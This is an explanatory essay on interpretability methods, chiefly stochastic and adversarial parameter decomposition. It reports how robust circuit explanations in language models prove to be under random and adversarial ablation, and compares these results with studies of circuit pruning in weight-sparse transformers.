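
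1. Run the original network and record the activation a that enters each weight matrix.
2. For each subcomponent, compute v_c · a, the amount of its input direction that is present.
3. Feed this number into a tiny network, which returns the subcomponent's causal importance g_c, between 0 and 1.
4. Draw r_c uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the mask to m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c.
5. Run the network with each matrix W replaced by W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, and compare the output with the original.

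The mask is drawn uniformly between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full, one with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5%, and one with g = 1 must stay intact. Causal importance is a prediction of how much of a subcomponent must be kept, and training tests that prediction by random ablation.

Every subcomponent has its own tiny network, with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons in most of the experiments. A clipping function keeps g between 0 and 1. During training, the function has a slight slope outside this range so a value at either limit can still change.

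There are four losses:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ ( W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ )²

L_stochastic = D( f(x | W′), f(x | W) )

L_layerwise = (1/L) · Σ D( f(x | W′ in matrix l only), f(x | W) )

L_importance = Σ |g_c|ᵖ

N is the number of weights and L the number of matrices. The outer sum in the faithfulness loss runs over all the weights, and the one in the layerwise loss over the matrices l. D measures the difference between two outputs, such as squared error for the toy models or KL divergence for a language model. The total is

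L_faithfulness + β₁ · L_stochastic + β₂ · L_layerwise + β₃ · L_importance

The layerwise loss is less noisy than the stochastic loss because the rest of the network stays intact. The importance loss is essential because without it the tiny networks could set every g to 1, which would prevent any damage. One random mask per step was enough. SPD has no simplicity penalty because a rank-one matrix is already simple.

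### Why the masks have to be random

If the mask equalled g, the tiny networks could do some of the computation themselves by controlling which subcomponents are on. Suppose a matrix in the pentagon network is the identity matrix, which copies the two hidden numbers unchanged. It has rank 2, so an accurate decomposition needs two subcomponents, both active whenever an input is on.

Another decomposition needs only one active subcomponent per input instead of two. It uses five subcomponents that each copy one of the pentagon's five directions, so when one input is on, the matching subcomponent alone reproduces the hidden vector. These five add up to 2.5 times the identity, but two filler subcomponents that are never active can supply the missing −1.5 times the identity. The sum is then correct, although the real network does not sort inputs this way.

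Random masks make this shortcut fail. The filler and the four other copiers have g = 0, so the masks turn them on by random amounts. For a hidden vector of length 1, the copied vector is correct on average but has an expected squared error of about 0.31. The accurate decomposition has no error because both its subcomponents have g = 1 and stay fully on.

### How causal importance differs from a hard concrete mask

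Training a hard concrete mask turns unneeded components off almost all the time, so the resulting circuit has to work without them. In SPD, the learned value g only sets the mask's lower limit. An unneeded subcomponent has g = 0, but its mask still averages ½ and is almost never exactly 0. The output therefore has to stay the same as the masks on unneeded subcomponents vary, which is closer to mechanistic faithfulness.

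The gradients behave differently too. Clipping often blocks them in a hard concrete mask, but in SPD the mask rises with g at a rate of 1 − r, which is positive for almost every draw. If L is the damage, its expected slope with respect to g at g = 0 is

∫₀¹ (1 − m) · (dL/dm) dm

with the other masks held fixed. The slope at m = 1, the only one attribution patching uses, gets no weight here. In the saturated example above, the damage from weakening A has an expected slope of −0.80 at g = 0, so training strongly favours raising A's importance. The gradient score was 0.034. With a penalty of 0.1 · g, g settles at about 0.5, because A can lose half its strength while the output falls by only 0.075.

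SPD also detects that two backups matter, but it gives them unequal importance. If either can produce the output alone, g = (0, 0) leaves an expected shortfall of ¼ and g = (1, 0) leaves none. For any penalty below ¼ per unit of g, training therefore keeps one backup, and chance determines which. Either choice satisfies mechanistic faithfulness, since the output survives any ablation of the backup that isn't kept. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey note that, because of self-repair, an output may survive the loss of a subcomponent that their method marks as important.

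Learning the subcomponents can remove some of this arbitrariness. If two backups lie in the same matrix and read the same direction v, they add up to a single rank-one matrix, (u₁ + u₂)vᵀ. Backups in different layers cannot merge this way.

### Results on toy models

Both methods decomposed the pentagon network and a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 hidden units. Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of a learned piece matches that of the corresponding column of W, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The length ratio is the piece's length divided by the column's.

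| Network | APD: cosine / length | SPD: cosine / length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units | 0.998 / 0.893 | 1.000 / 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units | 0.996 / 0.935 | 1.000 / 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden units, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000 / 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden units, with identity matrix | failed | 1.000 / 1.031 |

APD already had the directions almost right in the first two networks, since a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than four degrees. SPD mainly improved the lengths there, because APD's components were about 7–11% too short.

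The last two networks have an identity matrix between the hidden layer and the output. SPD split this matrix into the smallest possible number of subcomponents, two in the smaller network and ten in the larger. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for W and shrank all but five almost to zero. It avoided splitting the weights into finer and finer pieces when given extra capacity, a common problem with methods that decompose activations. APD did not find the right components in these networks.

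SPD also handled deeper networks than APD, which had worked on a network with 50 neurons across two layers but struggled with more than two layers. SPD decomposed a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions, and found subcomponents for each function in all three layers.

### The disputed output matrix

APD and SPD give different decompositions of the network that computes 100 functions. This network should map each of its 100 inputs x to x + ReLU(x), but it has only 50 neurons. An input matrix feeds the neurons from a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and an output matrix writes their results back to it. Both methods split the input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function. APD also split the output matrix into roughly 100 pieces, whereas SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that tend to be active together and so form one component of rank 50.

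Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey did not know in advance which answer was right. They now think APD's was wrong because k was badly chosen. Their evidence is that SPD's subcomponents for the input matrix match the original weights more closely and do not include parts of a second function.

A mathematical argument also supports their answer. Nothing nonlinear comes after the output matrix, so nothing can remove the effect of a partly ablated piece. A piece is safe to ablate by any amount only if its input direction is at right angles to the neurons' current activations. With one piece for each function, every piece would have to respond to its own activation vector and not to the other 99. This requires 100 linearly independent activation vectors, but 50 neurons allow at most 50. The input matrix doesn't have this problem because the 100 inputs lie along independent directions in a space of 1,000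 dimensions. One hundred output pieces could still approximately meet this condition if some damage were tolerated.

SPD's result depends on the weight of the importance penalty, β₃. When β₃ was too high, SPD also split the output matrix into about one piece per function. But the importance values then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose, so one could tell something was wrong.

This network may be a poor model of realistic ones in any case. It was meant to resemble networks that can perform more computations than they have neurons because only a few of those computations are active at once. Braun and colleagues suspected that it might work differently, and a later analysis by Bhagat and colleagues, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey cite, concludes that it probably does.

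### Were the gradient scores to blame?

It would be easy to read these results as a victory of learned importance over gradients. But SPD changed several things at once, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggest four reasons for its success without testing them separately:

- It needs no fixed k.
- Gradients reach every subcomponent on every input, instead of only the top k.
- It has no simplicity penalty to shrink the components.
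- It learns importance by ablation instead of estimating it from a gradient.

The better lengths are the clearest numerical gain in the table, but they probably have little to do with the scores. Braun and colleagues attributed the shrinkage in the first two networks to a conflict between the simplicity penalty and reconstruction, and much of the shrinkage in the 100-function network to k. These toy networks also contain no attention, so a saturated softmax, which Braun and colleagues give as an example of where gradient scores fail, could not have occurred.

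An appendix to the APD paper comes closest to a separate test. Braun and colleagues kept the gradient scores and the top-k rule but forced each component to have rank one in every layer of the two-layer network. Components no longer combined two complete functions, and the spreading of one function over several components almost disappeared, even with k still at 1.28. Much of APD's trouble in this network therefore came from the form of its components.

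In another early experiment, however, Braun and colleagues kept the gradient scores but replaced the top-k rule with a penalty on the scores. This worked less well than top-k, for reasons they could not identify, so k was probably not the only problem. They did not explore this version thoroughly, and it changed the training signal as well as the selection.

I would expect ablation to be the better guide in a large language model, given the saturation and cancellation that researchers have measured there.

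 The toy results by themselves are only weak evidence for this, because no experiment changed the scoring rule and left everything else alone.

### Sensitivity to seeds and penalties

SPD is easier to tune than APD, but it still needs tuning. Its results were consistent across random seeds for the pentagon network but varied for the two- and three-layer networks, possibly because some random starting values are unfavourable. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly too large, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey do not know why.

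The penalty weight β₃ ranged from 0.003 for the pentagon network to 0.000005 for the three-layer one, a factor of 600. Some of this difference comes from the exponent p and the scale of the losses, which also varied, so the factor overstates how precisely β₃ must be set. With no noise and no interference from inactive parts, any β₃ just above zero would work. In practice, a β₃ that is too low leaves several subcomponents active for the same function. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, the developers' own summary, describes the remaining sensitivity as "non-trivial".

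Choosing β₃ is harder when nobody knows the right decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggest inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and checking that SPD recovers it. They also advise checking that some importance values reach 1 on most inputs, since too strong a penalty keeps them below 1.

### The first transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to transformers. The original importance function takes one token at a time as input, but whether a token matters often depends on the others. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for processing "manager" than the first. If the two tokens have the same representation, this function must give both the same importance. Christensen and Smith therefore put a small attention layer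 in front of the tiny networks. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this reduced training speed from ten steps per second to six.

The first test used a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contains a special token twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed its first appearance. In the known solution, the first head marks the token that comes after the special one, and the second head finds the marked token and copies it to the end.

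SPD recovered this circuit, using a single subcomponent for each query and key matrix and for the first value matrix. It used 11 for the second value matrix, with about five active at a time, probably because that matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. Almost all the activity was at the positions where the two steps take place.

The attention pattern in the second layer stayed very close to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but the divergence in the first layer was 0.385. This larger divergence may be harmless. Only one position needs the first head, so SPD can remove the query subcomponent everywhere else. Attention at those positions then becomes uniform, which doesn't affect the answer but would make the average divergence over all positions large.

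### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original weights sharply lowered the probability of his sport, but had much less effect on the other athlete and on 100 other facts.

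Editing the original weights is a stronger test than checking the decomposition's own output, because the edited directions must affect the real model. It doesn't show that the facts are stored there. Christensen and Smith warn that one can often edit a fact in a layer that does not contain it. The model also still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the association in only one direction.

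Another risk of using only two sentences is that they leave most of the network unused, and SPD can build a new mechanism in the unused weights. Christensen and Smith often saw this in the last layer, where a few subcomponents can write the right answer directly. To counter this, they replace only a random subset of the decomposed layers in each run, so a new mechanism has to work alongside the original weights in the other layers and cannot rely on the rest of the decomposition. The problem should be smaller on a large, varied dataset, because a subcomponent that always writes "golf" would make predictions worse on most other text.

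### Larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model on general text, using adversarial ablations as well as random ones. Roughly 10,000 subcomponents, about a quarter of the total, were used at all, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position. A single mask for the whole dataset would have had to keep nearly all 10,000.

The paper also corrects SPD's assumption that a rank-one matrix is always simple enough. Some subcomponents appeared to serve two unrelated purposes, one when the input pointed strongly along v and another when it pointed strongly the opposite way. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a subcomponent is important, so splitting such a subcomponent in two lowers the total penalty.

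It is less clear whether learning importance from the final output works in much larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and trained each decomposition to reproduce its own matrix's output. In their method, a subcomponent is on when a matching feature is present in the activations, and off otherwise. They tried adding losses based on ablation, found mixed or negative effects, and left them out.

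To compare interpretability, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai gave a language model four examples on which a subcomponent was active and one from a different subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, their method scored 0.62, while the method from the 2026 paper scored 0.20, no better than guessing. They trained the 2026 method themselves, at a scale its developers had not tried, so better settings might improve its score.

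The two methods also predict different things. A feature can be present at a matrix but have no effect on the final output because later layers suppress it. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai's method would count the matching subcomponent as active, while SPD should give it an importance of 0. The odd-one-out test measures whether a subcomponent responds to recognisable inputs, which helps with interpreting it, but does not test whether the model could do without the subcomponents that are off.

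## Is surviving random ablation enough to show that an explanation is faithful?

Mechanistic faithfulness requires the output to survive every possible ablation of the components that an explanation leaves out. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) checks only a random sample of those ablations, and the average error over a sample can be low even if a few ablations would cause very large errors. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for such ablations in a small language model. They found an explanation with only six parts that did very well under random ablation but failed completely under ablations chosen to break it.

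### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose 10,000 components play no useful part in an output, but each has a tiny side effect on the logit difference. Half of them add 0.001 and half subtract 0.001, so the total is zero when all of them are on. If every component gets a random mask between 0 and 1, most of the side effects still cancel. A uniform draw has a variance of 1/12, so the standard deviation of the total is

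0.001 · √(10,000 / 12) ≈ 0.03

Removing only the 5,000 negative components shifts the logit difference by 5, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 148.

Random sampling will almost certainly never find this ablation. By a standard inequality for sums of independent variables, the chance that a random mask raises the logit difference by even 0.5 is less than 1 in 10²¹. A gradient search finds it easily, because one backward pass gives the slope for all 10,000 mask entries, and the signs of the slopes show which components to remove.

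The gap between the worst shift and the typical one widens as researchers divide a network into more components. With n components of this kind, the worst shift is √(3n) times the typical one, which is about 17 times for 100 components and 173 times for 10,000.

A small average error under random masks puts almost no limit on the worst-case error. If the average were exactly zero, the worst-case error would be zero too, because the random masks can take any value in the permitted range and the output changes continuously with the mask. But training always leaves some error.

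### Components that cancel

Random masks do better when a few large effects cancel. The earlier components A and B have effects of +2 and −2, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one does not. The usual test of a circuit therefore misses them. Under random masks the output shifts by 2 · |m_A − m_B|, which averages 0.67, and training would penalize an error of that size.

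Random ablation therefore improves on a single fixed mask. But it can still miss errors spread over thousands of small effects, because those errors average out in nearly every sample.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

SPD sets the mask on a subcomponent to g + (1 − g) · r, where g is its causal importance and r is random. Bushnaq and colleagues call r the source. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's random masks and adds a second loss in which an optimiser, the adversary, sets the sources:

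1. Run the network with the current masks and compute the KL divergence from the original output.
2. Compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to every source.
3. Move the sources in the direction that increases the divergence, and return any that leave the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer limit.
4. After a few repetitions, train the subcomponents and the importance predictions to lower the divergence under the resulting masks.

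The adversary cannot ablate a subcomponent with g = 1, because its mask is 1 for every value of the source. But it can remove or keep the part of each weight matrix that remains after subtracting all the subcomponents. This remainder always has an importance of 0, so training cannot leave useful computation in it.

The random and adversarial losses have equal weight. The random loss mainly stops training from stalling at the start. It also keeps training from making the decomposition worse under ordinary ablations to improve it under extreme ones.

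A thorough search at every training step would take too much compute, so the adversary keeps its sources from one batch to the next and updates them only three times per step. Each slot in the batch has its own sources but receives a new text every time, which limits how far the sources can adapt to any one text. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new search on each batch, take more steps and use the same sources for every text. They start a new search in case the persistent sources got stuck during training and stopped finding bad ablations.

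The 67-million-parameter model was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The decomposition covers about 28 million of the model's parameters and leaves out the embeddings. A separate eight-layer transformer predicts the importance values from the activations entering all 24 weight matrices. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

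A network that large can easily learn to pick masks that produce the right output by themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues report almost perfect reconstruction when they train with the importance values as the masks, but they do not count this as evidence of faithfulness. They leave the reconstruction loss for these masks out of training and use it only as a secondary check.

### How much attack the decomposition survives

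Under random masks, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.24. Under adversarial masks it depends heavily on how long the adversary searches:

| Steps of attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 possible tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model's divergence is much higher, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model. The adversary has changed only parts with a predicted importance below 1.

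Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160. They suspect that training against a better adversary could make it much more robust. The adversarial loss did help, since an otherwise identical run without it had higher prediction errors, especially when the masks removed subcomponents almost completely.

The decomposition also loses accuracy without any attack. Under random masks, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27% of its training compute. With the importance values as masks, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 9%.

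Adversarial training also doesn't lead to a single decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with different random seeds, matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.28 for the rank-one matrices, compared with 0.01 before training. They think there may be many equally faithful ways to divide up the same weights.

### "The princess lost her crown"

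The clearest comparison between random and adversarial masks comes from a single sentence. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to know which subcomponents produced this prediction.

They froze the decomposition and took only the subcomponents with nonzero importance somewhere in this sentence. Then they learned new importance values that kept "her" probable at this one position while using as few subcomponents as possible. They call the result an attribution graph because they also estimate the links between the remaining subcomponents. They built three graphs, using different masks in each search, and tested each graph under up to three kinds of mask. The last three columns show the probability of "her".

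| Masks during the search | Subcomponents kept | Importance values as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance values only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four steps of adversarial search reduce the first graph's probability of "her" to almost nothing, even though the graph is an excellent explanation by the usual standard. It has six parts, gives the right word a higher probability than the full model does, and scores even higher under random ablation, which it wasn't trained for. Training with random masks more than doubled the size of the graph but did not make it robust.

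The six subcomponents are not spurious. Four of them form a path from the word "princess" to the position of "lost" that carries the information that a princess is female. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. These paths correspond almost exactly to the strongest ones in the 150-subcomponent graph. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last subcomponent of the first path from the original model, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

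They think the small graph omits the parts of the network that suppress other predictions. Six subcomponents are enough when everything else is off, because there is nothing to suppress. When the adversary turns some of the rest back on, the model predicts other words.

An early sign of this weakness appeared on a slightly different prompt, "The lady lost her crown". The same six subcomponents at the same positions still predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895 when the importance values were used as masks, but only 0.275 under random masks.

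The test has two weaknesses. First, the search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than closeness to the original output, so even the largest graph raises the probability from 0.586 to 1.000. That graph is probably missing subcomponents that favour other words, which counts as a fault under the definition of mechanistic faithfulness. Second, the final attack had the same length and step size as the attacks used to build the largest graph. Since the full decomposition gets much worse under longer attacks, 0.443 may well be too favourable.

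"The prince lost his crown" gave similar results. The model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512, and a graph of 160 subcomponents still gives it 0.383 under attack. That graph shares 95 subcomponents with the graph for "princess", including those that respond to the verb. Here too, a search without random or adversarial masks found a graph of six subcomponents that worked only when it was not attacked. On the "princess" sentence, those six predict "his", which suggests that the model treats the male pronoun as a default.

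### Closing a bracket

In the second case study, the model reads "< u , v" and predicts ">" with probability 0.547. The adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents. A search that used only the importance values as masks kept 14, and the resulting graph also failed completely under attack.

This case includes a check that does not depend on the adversary. Attention in the model's second layer carries information about the opening bracket forward to the position of "v". Removing the graph's five attention output subcomponents in that layer has the following effects on the probability of ">":

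| Where they are removed | Masks on the rest | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.015 |
| Graph with 158 subcomponents | adversarial | 0.021 |
| Graph with 158 subcomponents | importance values | about 1.000 |

The original model clearly needs these subcomponents. The adversarial test also shows this, while the ordinary test makes them look irrelevant. This is only one example, but it is better evidence for the adversarial test than the low scores alone, because ablating them in the original model involves no specially chosen masks.

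The same graph contains subcomponents that matter little by themselves. Removing all but one of its last-layer attention output subcomponents lowers the probability in the original model only from 0.547 to 0.498. Some of the 158 subcomponents may be in the graph mainly because an adversary could exploit their absence.

### Why the links still come from gradients

The masks select subcomponents, but they don't show which subcomponent influences which. For that, Bushnaq and colleagues return to gradients:

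link strength = (∂a_target / ∂a_source) · a_source · g_source

Here a is how much of a subcomponent's input direction is present, and g is the subcomponent's importance. The last factor removes links from subcomponents that the output does not need.

The method uses gradients to measure only the direct effect of one subcomponent on another. Blocking the gradient at every other subcomponent during the backward pass leaves only the direct path. Gradients also take much less compute than exact ablation, since 150 subcomponents have up to 11,175 pairs and ablating each link would need a separate run.

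Gradient scores still have their usual errors. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that links will look too weak when attention is saturated. The accuracy of the scores should depend on the type of link. Between one subcomponent's output and the input of a query, key, value or MLP, the only nonlinearity is normalisation. Links into the output matrix of an MLP or attention layer pass through neurons or a softmax, where a single gradient can badly misestimate the link's strength.

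Ablation determines which subcomponents stay in the graph, so a wrong link cannot remove one, but it can mislead people about how the graph works. The list of 150 subcomponents for "her" comes from ablation, while the account of two main pathways comes from the largest gradient scores, checked with a few ablations. Even correct link strengths would describe only how much one part affects another on this input, which is not enough to compute the output.

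### The case for a strict test

The main argument for requiring robustness to every combination of ablations is that explanations that explain nothing can meet weaker requirements. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example, which extends one that Braun and colleagues used against simple sums of components. For each text in the dataset, there is a component that reproduces the model's output on that text. Its importance is 1 on that text and 0 on every other. One more component, whose importance is always 0, makes the sum equal the original weights.

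This decomposition reproduces every output perfectly with a single component, but it is just a lookup table that one could build without examining the inside of the model. It fails once the other components no longer have to be fully off, because they interfere with the one that should produce the output.

The example is a good argument against fixed masks but a weaker one for using an adversary, since thousands of unrelated components at random strengths would also ruin the output.

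A second argument concerns combining explanations. Suppose the set S₁ explains the model's output on input x₁, and S₂ explains its output on x₂. If both sets are mechanistically faithful, a network that keeps everything in either set should handle both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

An explanation of "princess" and an explanation of "prince" might each work alone but fail together. If explanations still worked when combined, researchers could in principle build up from single sentences to whole behaviours, and eventually to the whole model.

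Surviving random ablation does not guarantee that explanations for different inputs can be combined. The combined set corresponds to one particular mask, with some extra components fully on and all others fully off, and random draws almost never come close to it. An adversarial test covers this mask, along with many others that nobody would ever use. A more direct test would switch on the components that are important for other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a better adversary might concentrate on masks of roughly this kind. They don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine.

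Some practical evidence suggests that training on many ablations helps. Transcoders, a popular alternative, replace each MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders on the original model's activations. With those activations as input, the best of these transcoders raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead had to work with the output of the earlier ones, they raised it by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. Because VPD trains on both adversarial and random masks, this result doesn't show how much each kind helps.

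### Can the test be too strict?

An unrestricted adversary would also reject explanations that most people would accept. Researchers believe that networks can contain more circuits than neurons, with only a few circuits in use at a time, though the idle ones still add a little noise. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, describes a related problem called interference weights. These are connections between components that are useless or even harmful, and they exist only because all the components share one residual stream.

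The 10,000 components with effects of ±0.001 could be such circuits. In normal use their effects cancel, so it seems reasonable to say the model does not use them. But an adversary can add up all the positive effects and shift the output by 5.

This is why Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same sources for a whole batch. Suppose each side effect is positive or negative at random on each input. For a batch of 128 inputs, one shared mask can shift a single input by 5, but it can shift all of them by only about 0.35. If the signs are the same on every input, as they would be if the decomposition had a systematic flaw, one mask can shift the whole batch by 5. The adversary can therefore still exploit systematic flaws when sources are shared, but it has a much harder time exploiting random noise.

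The decomposition's failures are unlikely to come from noise on a few unlucky inputs, because its divergence of 40.2 is an average over 128 texts of 512 tokens each, with masks shared between the texts.

Sharing is impossible for a graph that explains a single sentence, so Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the subcomponents with nonzero importance on that sentence, and they give the rest random masks. This excludes most idle circuits but probably still leaves hundreds of subcomponents that the adversary can tune to one prediction. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a single-sentence graph than against a whole decomposition. Ablating the bracket subcomponents in the original model matters so much because it avoids this objection.

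The test is also stricter than necessary because the adversary can remove part of a mechanism and keep the rest, whereas an explanation would include or exclude the whole mechanism. This can happen because several subcomponents may belong to one mechanism, and VPD groups them only after training.

Bushnaq and colleagues have no precise answer to how much robustness is enough. They propose judging it by the ablations people want to make. For example, if someone removes a model's knowledge of biology, the model should behave normally on everything else. The mask for this edit is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input, and if it does, the model does worse only on that input. They accept that leaving out idle circuits is not completely faithful, but think the much shorter description is usually worth it.

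This standard is sensible, but it makes faithfulness depend on what the explanation is for. An explanation may need only six subcomponents to show which parts carry the gender of "princess", but it needs far more to show that the rest of the model is irrelevant.

### Would published circuits fail?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the problem probably affects any method that uses masks without an adversary to find important parts of a network, which they say includes "a large fraction" of the published work on finding subnetworks. Most of these methods use the learned mask as the ablation, so they never test during training what happens when the excluded parts are partly on.

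In a comment under a 2026 post on sparse circuits, someone who works on parameter decomposition explains how such a search can go wrong. In a large network, one can get almost any result with very few components by choosing which others to ablate. Many of the ablated components are important, but the search selects them so that the effects of losing them cancel to produce the desired result.

The charge is plausible, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not test any published circuit, and their own small graphs were unusually easy to overfit because each came from one sentence and one target word. Edge Pruning instead learns one mask for hundreds of prompts and compares the pruned model's output with the full model's. Ablations whose effects happen to cancel on one sentence are less likely to cancel on hundreds of prompts, especially on separate test prompts.

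Most circuit papers measure whether a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour when a particular baseline replaces everything else. Failing an adversarial test does not refute a finding of sufficiency under that baseline, but it undermines the further conclusion readers often draw, that the excluded components play no part in the behaviour.

In the completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran on their hand-found circuit, a greedy search found large discrepancies that testing random subsets had missed, which gives the criticism some support. But the test removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, which is different from switching excluded heads back on.

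### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models to have simple circuits by making most weights zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They pruned the models to isolate the parts responsible for particular tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in comparable ordinary models, and removing a circuit's components from the model severely damaged its performance on the task. This is good evidence that the components are necessary, but it doesn't show that the pruned circuit works the same way as the full model.

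In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked easy to understand, but four further tests gave reasons to doubt that they were faithful.

The first used a nonsensical task. In the normal version, the model reads a phrase such as "when mia was at the park," and predicts "she". Drori changed the right answer to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. There is no reason the full model would have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it more than 95% of the time. That circuit is larger than the one for the real task, which needed about 10 components, but it is still small.

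In the second test, Drori compared attention in the full and pruned models. In the full model, the head attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contains no queries or keys, so it attends equally to every word, and it works only because the remaining value components respond to names and almost nothing else. In the third test, Drori found components whose role differed between the two models. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation in the full model did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

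The fourth test is the most worrying, because it needs only ordinary prompts. The task was to complete sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her". The two names had different genders in every training prompt, so a circuit could use either the first name's gender, which is correct, or the opposite of the second name's gender, which works only on these prompts. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

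This conflicts with Gao's summary of the original work, which describes the circuits as global rather than dependent on particular inputs. However, Drori replaced removed activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used the mean. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, and Drori now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 components for the simple pronoun task. The results are evidence against this kind of pruning, not against training models with sparse weights.

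The final layer normalisation is part of the problem because it amplifies whatever is left after pruning, as it does in self-repair. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These larger circuits generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this correction alone isn't enough.

One reader objected that finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of random metal doesn't make screws meaningless. The reader was thinking of earlier work in which random networks contain small subnetworks that learn well. Drori answered that those subnetworks still need training, whereas a network with random weights can perform well on image tasks through masking alone. The reader accepted the point.

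Methods other than masking can also lead to such errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines transcoders that write to several layers at once, in a toy model whose true circuit is known. These transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same outputs.

Drori's tests show that a small, readable circuit can be wrong, but not that an adversary is the best way to find out. Checking attention patterns and trying slightly different prompts revealed serious faults without an adversary. These checks are easier to interpret than an adversarial score because a failure on an ordinary prompt can't be dismissed as exploited noise. But they find only the faults that someone thinks to look for, while an adversarial search covers thousands of combinations at once.

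Weight-sparse models would be a good place to use both. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, they are very expensive to train but have no interference weights. An adversary would therefore have less harmless noise to exploit, and a circuit that failed would be harder to defend.
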